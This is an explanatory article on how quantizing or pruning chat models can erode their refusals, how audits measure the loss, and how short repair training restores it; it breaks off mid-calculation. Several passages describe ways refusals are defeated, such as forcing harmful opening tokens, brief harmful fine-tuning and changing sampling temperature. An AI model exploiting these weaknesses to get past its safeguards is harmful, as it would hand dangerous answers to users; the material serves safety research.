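# Brief safety patching of language models after pruning or quantization

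## What compression does to a model and what a short repair is

A language model is a large collection of numbers called weights. Two common ways to shrink a model are quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes some weights. People compress models to fit them on a phone or laptop, or to make them cheaper to run on a server. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes the chat models on phones and laptops as mostly 4-bit copies of the model the developer evaluated. Often a third party makes the copy with a single command and usually checks only its capability.

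A compressed model can do nearly as well as the original on standard tests and still respond differently to harmful requests. A short repair is a small change made after compression, usually a brief round of training, to try to restore the original's refusals. The original is the uncompressed model, at full precision and with all its weights. A build is one compressed version of it, with its own method, bit-width or share of removed weights, and settings. Research on repairing builds is limited. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note this about quantized models in *Q-resafe* and designed a repair for them. Much of the other evidence comes from comparable cases, such as full-precision models in which fine-tuning has weakened refusals.

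### How chat models learn to refuse

Pre-training on large amounts of text teaches a model only to continue text. Developers then teach it to answer questions and decline harmful ones, typically in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of them refusals. Preference training then pushes it towards better answers and away from worse ones. This second stage may use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model's own replies according to a learned score, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

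A model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. The chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, but for only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pre-training had evidently already taught these models how to continue a refusal, and safety training mostly had to teach them to begin one. As the researchers forced more opening tokens of a harmful answer onto the chat models, the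 share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that safety training changes little beyond the opening of a reply because later tokens provide little training signal. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability *p*, so training pushes up that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.9 for an unexpected token with *p* = 0.1, but only 0.01 for an expected one with *p* = 0.99. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", the base model already assigns high probability to the rest, so little remains to learn. Their proof assumes that late tokens are nearly certain. Real prose is less predictable, and they count probabilities of around 0.5 as already high, so the late signal probably weakens without vanishing. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking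 Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive training signal from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only its own.

A refusal can depend on one opening token being only slightly more probable than another, and a modest change to the weights may reverse that order. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. After six updates, its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Rounding errors do not target refusal as this training did. Still, because refusal is concentrated in the opening tokens, restoring them may restore most of it, which gives some reason to hope that a repair can be short.

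### Quantization

Uncompressed models commonly use 16 bits per weight. A quantizer replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of levels and stores only that level's index. A four-bit index allows 16 levels.

Take a group of weights that runs from −0.12 to 0.12. Sixteen evenly spaced levels leave 15 gaps, so the step between levels is 0.24 / 15 = 0.016. A weight of 0.045 lies 10.3 steps above the bottom of the range. The quantizer stores the integer 10, and when the model runs, the software turns it back into −0.12 + 10 × 0.016 = 0.040. In general, for *b* bits and a group with minimum *m*:

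step *s* = (maximum − minimum) / (2^*b* − 1)

stored integer *q* = round((*w* − *m*) / *s*)

recovered weight = *m* + *s* × *q*

The error can reach half a step, and the step depends strongly on the number of bits:

| Bits | Levels | Step | 0.045 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0009 | 0.0447 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0160 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0343 | 0.0514 | 0.0064 |

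Quantizers work on small groups of weights so that an extreme weight widens the range, and therefore the step size, only within its own group. Each group needs its own scale and offset, which take extra storage. In Kaya's builds, nominal 4-bit weights take 4.5 bits each with groups of 64 and 5 bits each with groups of 32.

Quantization reduces general ability only slightly until the number of bits gets very low. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compared builds of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five benchmarks, where the uncompressed model averaged 69.47. An 8-bit build was 47% smaller and scored 69.41, and a popular 4-bit build was 69% smaller and scored 69.15. The most aggressive 3-bit build was 77% smaller but scored 65.49, with a drop of more than nine points in school mathematics. The benchmarks cover mathematics, common sense, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness,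 but they don't measure how often the model refuses harmful requests.

Most quantized models come from post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model using at most a small sample of text. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) quantized models of about 175 billion weights in roughly four GPU hours. Quantization-aware training instead rounds during training, so that the weights can settle where rounding does less harm. It takes much more computation and needs an approximate gradient, because a rounded value stays constant and then jumps, which gives training no usable gradient.

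Plain rounding to the nearest level works well at 8 bits and loses accuracy below that, and several of the common formats exist to reduce that loss:

- **GPTQ** runs sample text, the calibration set, through the model and records the inputs *X* to each layer. It then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖*WX* − Ŵ*X*‖², the squared change in the layer's output. It rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns still to come, so that they cancel part of the error.
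- **AWQ**, from Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, finds the input channels with the largest activations (the values that flow through the network), multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factor. The product stays the same, but the rounding error on those weights shrinks. In a 3-bit version of the model OPT-6.7B, doubling the top 1% of channels cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.54 to 11.92. The uncompressed model had 10.86.
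- **NF4**, which *QLoRA* (2023) introduced, has 16 unevenly spaced levels. It takes them from the quantiles of a normal distribution so that each level receives about the same number of weights, which crowds the levels near zero, where most weights lie.
- **GGUF** is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It holds many rounding schemes. In the label Q4_K_M, the 4 gives the nominal bits and the K marks a newer family that nests small groups inside blocks of 256 weights. The reasoning behind that family's design was never explicitly laid out, according to *Llamas on the Web* (2026).

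Two builds can therefore both count as 4-bit and carry quite different rounding errors.

### Pruning

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, sets the smallest weights to zero until the model reaches the desired sparsity, the share of weights that are zero. It works for small networks but performs poorly on large language models, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) notes. A small weight can still matter a lot if it multiplies a large input.

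Wanda, the method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), takes the input into account. It scores each weight as |*w*| × ‖*x*‖, where ‖*x*‖ is the overall size of the matching input across a calibration set, and removes the lowest-scoring weights separately for each output neuron. Suppose one weight is 0.10 with an input of size 1, and another is 0.02 with an input of size 20. Magnitude pruning would drop the second weight, but Wanda scores them 0.10 and 0.40 and drops the first. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones, much like GPTQ. This takes more computation, but *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT.

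Depth pruning removes whole layers, or blocks, and the smaller model then runs without special software. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) chose layers by Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output. They first removed the layers with the lowest scores, which barely change the direction of their input. Even so, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost all of its function-calling ability after they removed two of its sixteen layers. The usual remedy is healing, a short fine-tuning run to recover lost abilities. In this study, the pruned model learned from answers that the unpruned model generated.

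### Why compression can discard refusal

One explanation is that GPTQ's objective counts errors only on the inputs *X* that the calibration text produces. If harmful requests activate a pattern in a layer that ordinary text rarely activates, the rounded weights can be badly wrong for that pattern while barely raising the measured error. Wanda has the same weakness, since it gives low scores to weights whose inputs stay small on the calibration text. Calibration text is usually general. Lin and colleagues drew theirs from pre-training data to avoid fitting the quantized model to one task. Chen and colleagues measured safety losses after quantization with harmless calibration data. They give a similar explanation, blaming objectives designed to preserve usefulness.

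Calibration text cannot be the whole explanation, because plain rounding uses none and Kaya found that it also changes refusal. Rounding made one model more likely to continue a harmful answer and another less likely to comply with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). General measures do not reliably reveal these changes. When Kaya added half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the likelihood the model assigned to ordinary replies barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points.

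Adding refusals to the calibration text may not be enough either. Dhoka and colleagues included examples from a safety set in the 126 texts they used to choose which layers to remove, and the refusal score still fell in all four models. Block Influence measures how much a layer changes the direction of its input, which is a rather indirect guide to whether the model will still refuse after that layer is removed.

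### Low-rank adapters

Many repairs use the method from *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix *W* with *k* rows and *d* columns, the adapter is a product *BA*, where *B* has *k* rows and *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The layer then computes *Wx* + *BAx*. The adapter has *r* × (*k* + *d*) trainable numbers, where *r* is called the rank. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and rank 16, the adapter has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in the matrix.

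*BaLoRA* (2026) explains that *B* usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the behaviour of the frozen model. After training, a developer can merge *BA* into *W* so that the adapter adds no overhead at run time. In a quantized model, though, rounding the sum again can erase small changes.

The saving depends on the rank. Q-resafe's default rank is 2,048, at which the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains as many numbers as the matrix itself. Chen and colleagues also limit the change by updating only the 60% of weights that score as most important for safety.

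### What counts as a repair

A repair starts from a compressed model, a set of prompts and, usually, the uncompressed model. In Q-resafe, both models answer every prompt, and preference training then moves the compressed model towards the uncompressed model's answers. Chen and colleagues suggest using another well-aligned model when the original is unavailable. The repair produces a patch, which may be an adapter, a set of changed weights, or a learned prefix (trained vectors that the software places before the prompt).

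A developer can instead protect a model before compression, by strengthening its refusals, or during compression, by having the quantizer keep selected weights at 16 bits. A repair starts with the compressed model, so people can also use it on a model that someone else compressed.

A successful repair meets three requirements. First, the model must refuse harmful requests about as often as it did before compression, even if that was not every time. Before quantization, Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat but 9.2% for Gemma-7B-Instruct. Second, the model must keep answering harmless requests, including those that merely sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR. Dhoka and colleagues account for this by averaging the refusal rate on 100 unsafe prompts with the answer rate on 100 benign ones, so a model that refuses everything scores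 0.5, the same as one that refuses nothing. Third, the model must keep its other abilities. Chen and colleagues check this with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks of general answer quality, but neither is designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

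## How much refusal compression removes, and how to measure it

A build needs repair only if compression has made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and published measurements of that loss vary widely. Three audits tested 4-bit builds of the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured a fall in refusal rate of 62 percentage points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured a fall of 0.4 points with NF4. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used NF4, and by its counts the model refused 11 more prompts out of 100 than before quantization. The audits differed in their quantization formats, some of their prompts, and some of their tools for recognizing refusals.

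### Quality can hold while refusal falls

Kadadekar tested the common shortcut of checking that a quantized model still writes good answers and assuming that it has kept its refusals too. The study covers six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights, and 45 builds of them (34 GGUF, five AWQ and six GPTQ). The baseline for each model was its 16-bit version or, where that was missing, the most precise build available. Kadadekar measured quality with BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare an answer with a reference text, and with a coherence score. The safety tests included refusal of harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used set.

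A build counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed the quality limit:

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
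| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers, compared with two of the 34 GGUF builds. In GGUF builds with a nominal 4 bits or more, the refusal rate, as labelled by a judge model, changed by at most 2.7 points, but one of the six Q4_K_M builds still failed Kadadekar's final checks.

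Quality rose in several of the worst builds, so a stricter quality threshold would not have screened them out. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, making 36 pairs. In every pair, quality and safety rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore rose by more than eight points, which is odd for rounding alone. Something else may also have changed, such as the prompt format or the software that ran the model. That could explain part of the lost refusal too, in which case correcting the format would be a better remedy than training.

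### A screen based on how refusals begin

Testing every build directly takes time, so Kadadekar built a screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It compares a build's refusals with the baseline's on four features: the share that use the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the openings, and the average length of a refusal. The index is a weighted sum:

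index = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + *w*₄*φ*₄

Each *φ* is the size of the change in one feature, scaled from 0 to 1 across all builds. Each weight *w* is proportional to how strongly that feature correlates with lost refusal. The share of distinct openings had the strongest correlation, with an absolute value of 0.78. Builds that lost more refusals tended to begin the remaining ones in more varied ways, which fits the importance of a refusal's opening tokens.

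With a cut-off of 0.10, the index placed 23 of the 45 builds in a low-risk group and flagged the other 22 for direct testing, including all ten in the table. Distinct openings alone would have caught nine of the ten. However, Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cut-off using these same builds. Refitting the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but ten out of ten is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 72%, and Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index for any other setup. The index may also save only a modest amount of work, because computing it requires the build's replies to harmful requests.

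Examining the model's activations worked less well for identifying dangerous builds. Earlier research had linked refusal to a direction in these activations. In every AWQ and GPTQ build that Kadadekar probed, this direction stayed almost parallel to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and it did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others.

### Builds that barely change or refuse more

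Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found almost no damage at 4 bits. They tested NF4 builds of Gemma-2-9B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 313 harmful prompts. Refusal rose by 0.4 to 3.5 points in all four models, and none gave a larger share of harmful answers. On 320 harmless prompts with alarming wording, refusal changed by at most one point.

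They also read the models' activations just before the reply began, and estimated how often a dangerous prompt evoked more safety-related words than a harmless one. A score of 0.5 would mean no distinction between the two. For Qwen3-1.7B, the score fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 at 4 bits. Prosvirnin and colleagues regard such a fall as an early warning. But the same 4-bit model's share of harmful answers also fell, from 20.4% to 18.8%, so a drop in the internal measure is a weak reason to start a repair.

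Testing only in English can miss safety losses that compression causes in other languages. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, used MultiJail, which has 315 unsafe prompts in each language, and averaged three runs. In English, the uncompressed Gemma-7B-Instruct gave safe responses 92.9% of the time, its AWQ build 93.7% and its GPTQ build 93.4%. In Korean, the uncompressed model gave safe responses 50.9% of the time, the AWQ build 45.3% and the GPTQ build 43.9%. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the GPTQ build's safe response rate was lower than the uncompressed model's by 0.1 percentage points in English, 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic.

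The loss of refusal also seems to depend on how often the model refused before compression. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights on the 520 AdvBench instructions. Before compression, Llama-3.2-1B refused 98.3% of them and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8%, and NF4 quantization changed both rates by less than a percentage point. SmolLM2-1.7B started at 63.1% and lost 18.5 points. The loss was statistically significant in four of the eight models, and no model had a significant gain. TinyLlama-1.1B refused only 1.2% before compression, so there was almost no refusal for quantization to remove or a repair to restore.

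### Changed answers and changed rates

An unchanged refusal rate can hide many changed answers. Li and colleagues ran the same 100 harmful prompts through six models before and after compression. They tested 8-bit and NF4 quantization, and magnitude pruning at 10% and 20% sparsity. They reported how many prompts changed outcome and how many of those went from a refusal to an answer. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the prompts that went the other way. In each cell below, the first number counts prompts that the model stopped refusing and the second counts prompts that it started refusing:

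| Model | NF4 | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

In Li and colleagues' tests of six models, NF4 quantization lowered the overall refusal rate in only one. Pruning lowered it in none at 10% and in three at 20%, by two to five points. Mistral-7B changed its response to 18 prompts under NF4, but its refusal rate stayed the same. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that compression systematically degrades refusal. Removing whole layers seems riskier, judging by Dhoka and colleagues' four models.

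Both numbers in each cell are useful. The first measures a real loss, because a new refusal of one request doesn't protect someone who receives a harmful answer to another. But if about as many prompts switch from refusal to compliance as from compliance to refusal, the compressed model has not become more willing to comply in general, and training it to refuse more could mostly add refusals that the uncompressed model never gave.

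When both models receive the same prompts, McNemar's test compares them using only the prompts on which their answers differ. If compression had no overall effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go in either direction. For Llama-3.2-1B with NF4, 21 answers changed and split 5 to 16. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2.7% of the time, compared with about 18% for the 7 to 2 split of Qwen-2.5-7B at 20% pruning. Across all 24 of Li and colleagues' builds, including the 8-bit ones, only the NF4 and 8-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B fall below the usual 5% threshold, and both refuse more than the original. About one of the 24 would fall below that threshold by chance.

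Abbas and colleagues used five times as many prompts, enough to establish losses of refusal in individual builds. Their rates imply that, with NF4, SmolLM2-1.7B stopped refusing 121 of the 520 instructions and started refusing 25 others. For Gemma-3-1B, the implied numbers are 62 and 30.

Sampling settings and batching can change a model's answers even when the weights stay the same. In one case from Chen and colleagues, lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past a refusal. Even without random sampling, Abbas and colleagues found that results from the 8-bit format LLM.int8() depend on which other prompts are in the same batch. Shuffling the prompts changed the refusal label of 35 of SmolLM2-1.7B's 520 responses at 8 bits, but of only one at 16 bits. A tester therefore has to hold both sampling settings and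 batches fixed before blaming a changed answer on compression.

### Keyword matching and judge models

Each of these counts depends on how responses are classified as refusals. The method that takes the least computation is searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Using a judge model to label each response takes more computation but handles unusual wording better.

Keyword matching can miss refusals and can also flag responses that are not refusals. Abbas and colleagues began with a list of 30 phrases and searched the first 200 characters of each response. In a sample of 90 responses that two people had labelled, the search found only a third of the refusals. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases, so the error rate in ordinary use would be lower. The search missed some refusals because one family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which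 was not in the list, and others because they began after a long preamble. After the researchers fixed both faults, the search found 80% of the refusals, and 80% of the responses it flagged were refusals.

Prosvirnin and colleagues found a more extreme case in a Qwen3 model with extra safety training. The model began its replies by explaining that the request was illegal, then offered an alternative. Their search for standard refusal patterns recorded a refusal rate of zero. The keyword list that Li and colleagues used can instead overcount refusals, because it includes "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful". A model could give full instructions with a warning attached and still count as having refused.

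An error that stays the same before and after compression does limited damage. Abbas and colleagues write the measured refusal rate as

measured rate = *s* × *π* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *π*)

where *π* is the true refusal rate, *s* is the share of refusals that the tool recognizes, and *c* is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that *c* is 1 and *s* is 0.80 throughout. If the true rate falls from 90% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 72% to 64%, so the tool understates the loss but gets its direction right. Now suppose that the true rate stays at 90%, but compression makes the model phrase its refusals differently, and *s* falls from 0.95 to 0.80. The measured rate drops from 85.5% to 72%, and the tester sees a loss of 13.5 points that never happened.

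Keyword matching and a classifier can disagree about the effect of compression. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) reports a comparable case in which the researchers left the weights alone and compressed the cache, the model's working record of the text so far. When they kept only 30% of the cache, the refusal rate measured by keywords fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, while a classifier's results barely changed.

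For weight quantization, less of the measured loss of refusal seems to be false. Averaged over the eight models, Abbas and colleagues' corrected keyword search measured a 4.7-point fall in refusal with NF4. After adjustment with the human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful answers rose by 2.6 points. About one point of the original 4.7 came from refusals that the search had missed, and another from responses that neither refused nor did harm. The adjustment assumes that, within each combination of keyword and classifier verdicts, people would label 16-bit and 4-bit responses alike. The human sample is too small to test this well, and a 2.6-point difference in the wrong direction would cancel the rise in harmful answers.

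Judge models also make mistakes. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 found 57% of the harmful answers in the labelled sample, and fewer than half of the answers it flagged were harmful. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, found about 82%, and about 79% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The human labels are uncertain too, because the two annotators agreed only moderately before they settled their differences.

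Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 responses. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that all ten builds in the table kept their classification. The exact size of each change in refusal rate is less certain. For one build of Mistral-7B, keywords and the first judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. By that judge's labels, no 3-bit GGUF build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B would miss the 10-point criterion. The 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds still show collapses by the same labels, with refusal rates changing by up to 57 points in AWQ builds and 51 in GPTQ builds.

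### Broken output

A badly damaged model may produce text that is neither a refusal nor an answer, and safety tests can score such text in opposite ways. Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Gemma-7B-Instruct with SmoothQuant, which stores both weights and activations in 8 bits. Models with Gemma's design can produce sudden activation spikes that such methods handle badly, and the quantized model wrote almost only nonsense. On the English MultiJail prompts, a judge with the options "safe", "unsafe" and "invalid" labeled 99.8% of the responses invalid and none unsafe. On Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, the classifiers gave the same model an ASR of 100%.

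A keyword search can produce the same error. The original search that Abbas and colleagues used counted an empty response as a refusal, so a model that always returned nothing would have had a perfect score.

Partial damage is harder to notice. In Korean, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave invalid responses to 72.2% of prompts, up from 58.1% for the uncompressed model. Safe responses fell from 15.2% to 6.9%, and unsafe ones from 26.3% to 20.5%, so the build looks safer if ASR is the only measure. Training it on refusals would address the wrong problem. It first needs to recover its ability to write Korean, perhaps through less aggressive quantization.

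### Over-refusal before any repair

Rounding alone can also change how often a model refuses harmless requests. Abbas and colleagues measured this with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which are worded like dangerous requests. With NF4, the average refusal rate over their eight models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but some individual models changed much more. Over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 5.2 in Llama-3.2-1B, and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 7.2 in SmolLM2-360M. All four changes were statistically significant. WildGuard supplied all of the refusal labels. The researchers could check only eight of them against a person's labels, and seven matched.

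A tester therefore needs the over-refusal rates of both the uncompressed model and the compressed model before repair. Without the compressed model's rate, anyone who repaired the 4-bit Qwen2.5-0.5B would probably blame the repair for refusals that rounding had caused. Qwen2.5-1.5B, by contrast, still refused about 99% of the harmful instructions at 4 bits but refused far fewer harmless ones than it did uncompressed. A repair that copied the uncompressed model's refusals too closely might undo that gain.

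### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose that a build gives no harmful answers to 100 harmful prompts. Its measured ASR is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in 100 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^100. At *p* = 1% that chance is 37%, so a clean result would be unremarkable. At *p* = 3% it is 4.8%. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual upper limit:

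*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%

If compression removes no refusals in a test of *n* prompts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of lost refusals is about 3/*n*. In Li and colleagues' data, Gemma-2-2B at 10% pruning lost no refusals on the 100 prompts, so pruning could still remove the refusal on up to about 3% of similar requests. The limit covers only requests like those in the test, so a clean result on direct English requests does not apply to jailbreaks or to requests in Korean.

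A limit of 3% is loose for a model like Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose ASR in Chen and colleagues' tests was only 0.3% before quantization. A quantized build could be several times worse than that and still give no harmful answers in a 100-prompt test. Showing with the same confidence that the true rate is below 1% takes about 300 prompts with no harmful answers, and showing that it is below 0.3% takes about 1,000.

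Small losses are also hard to detect in a paired comparison. If five answers change, all five will go in the same direction by chance 6.25% of the time. If six change, the figure is 3.1%. With 100 prompts, a net loss of fewer than six points, or a repair's recovery of fewer than six, therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level in McNemar's test.

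## Training on refusals and outputs from the uncompressed model

If tests show that a compressed model no longer refuses requests it should, developers can train it on answers from the uncompressed model, which still refuses them. The simplest method is to save those answers as text and fine-tune the compressed model on them. Distillation also uses the uncompressed model's token probabilities. Chen and colleagues compared supervised and preference training on quantized models, but most other studies that train compressed models measure abilities other than refusal.

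### The supervised repair, step by step

The developer first collects harmful prompts. *Q-resafe* also needs extra data, and *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes this need as a drawback of repairing a model after quantization.

The uncompressed model then answers each prompt, and the developer removes the harmful answers. Gemma-7B-Instruct had an ASR of 9.2% before quantization, so 1,000 similar prompts would produce about 92 harmful answers. A judge model that detected 82% of them, as WildGuard did in Abbas and colleagues' labelled sample, would leave about 17 in the training set.

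The training set also includes harmless prompts, again paired with the uncompressed model's answers. Without them, the compressed model could reduce its loss by refusing everything. Some of these prompts should sound dangerous, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse because of a single alarming word.

Finally, the developer trains the build on all the pairs. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

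loss = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the probability that the build gives to each token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over the response only. The build reads the prompt but gets no training signal for predicting it, since nobody wants it to learn to write harmful requests.

Supervised safety training gives every position in the answer the same weight, so a long explanation can add far more to the loss than the opening word, although the opening largely decides whether the build refuses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. For example, suppose the answer is "I cannot help", and the build gives these three words probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99. The loss is 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.63, mostly from the first word. A further hundred tokens of explanation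 at 0.90 each would add 10.5, about twenty times as much as the first word.

### Stock refusals or the teacher's own wording

A developer could pair every harmful prompt with one fixed refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that," which requires neither the uncompressed model nor filtering. But suppose the compressed model normally begins a refusal with "I" and gives "Sorry" a probability of only 0.02. The gradient on the logit for "Sorry" then has magnitude 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, even on prompts the compressed model already refuses, so much of the training goes into changing the wording. With the uncompressed model's own refusals as targets, those prompts produce little loss, and most of the loss comes from prompts the compressed model has stopped refusing.

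A stock sentence also makes the repair harder to measure, because a keyword search may recognize it more often than the build's earlier refusals.

The evidence that training on a model's own wording helps is indirect. Fu and colleagues trained five full-precision reasoning models on prompts from one dataset. When trained on answers from a larger external model, the models gave harmful answers to 34% to 51% of harmful test prompts, averaged over three benchmarks. When each model was trained on refusals it had written itself, the range fell to 1% to 42%, and all five models did better than with the external answers. However, the researchers had strictly instructed the models to refuse and had filtered the refusals with Llama Guard, so wording explains only part of the difference.

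Training on another model's refusals can make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o1-mini answer about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, then trained adapters for three full-precision models on its replies. On MultiJail, o1-mini had an attack success rate of only 3.1%, but training on its replies raised Gemma-2-2B's rate from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rate rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

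The content of the replies seems to explain much of this. A judge model classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which are harmless but discuss the dangerous subject. Removing the boundary answers reduced or reversed the damage. A filter that removes only harmful answers would have kept them, so a repair may need a stricter one. Training on jailbreak prompts alone also lowered the three models' scores on school mathematics by between 5 and 8 points, which is another reason to mix in ordinary tasks.

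### Matching probabilities

Text written by the uncompressed model records only the tokens it chose, without their probabilities. If that model gives refusing a probability of 0.55 and always writes its most likely token, the text shows a refusal, and supervised training on it pushes the compressed model's probability of refusing towards 1. Distillation on the uncompressed model's probabilities keeps the target at 0.55.

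The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If *p* is the teacher's distribution over the next token and *q* the student's, then

forward KL = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

reverse KL = Σ *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

where each sum runs over all possible next tokens. Both are zero when the distributions match. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes a student that neglects something the teacher would say. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so it penalizes a student for saying things that the teacher would not.

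Take the first token of a reply to a harmful request, and simplify the choice to refusing or complying. The teacher refuses with probability 0.95 and the student with probability 0.60:

forward KL = 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.40) = 0.437 − 0.104 = 0.33

reverse KL = 0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.95) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.05) = −0.276 + 0.832 = 0.56

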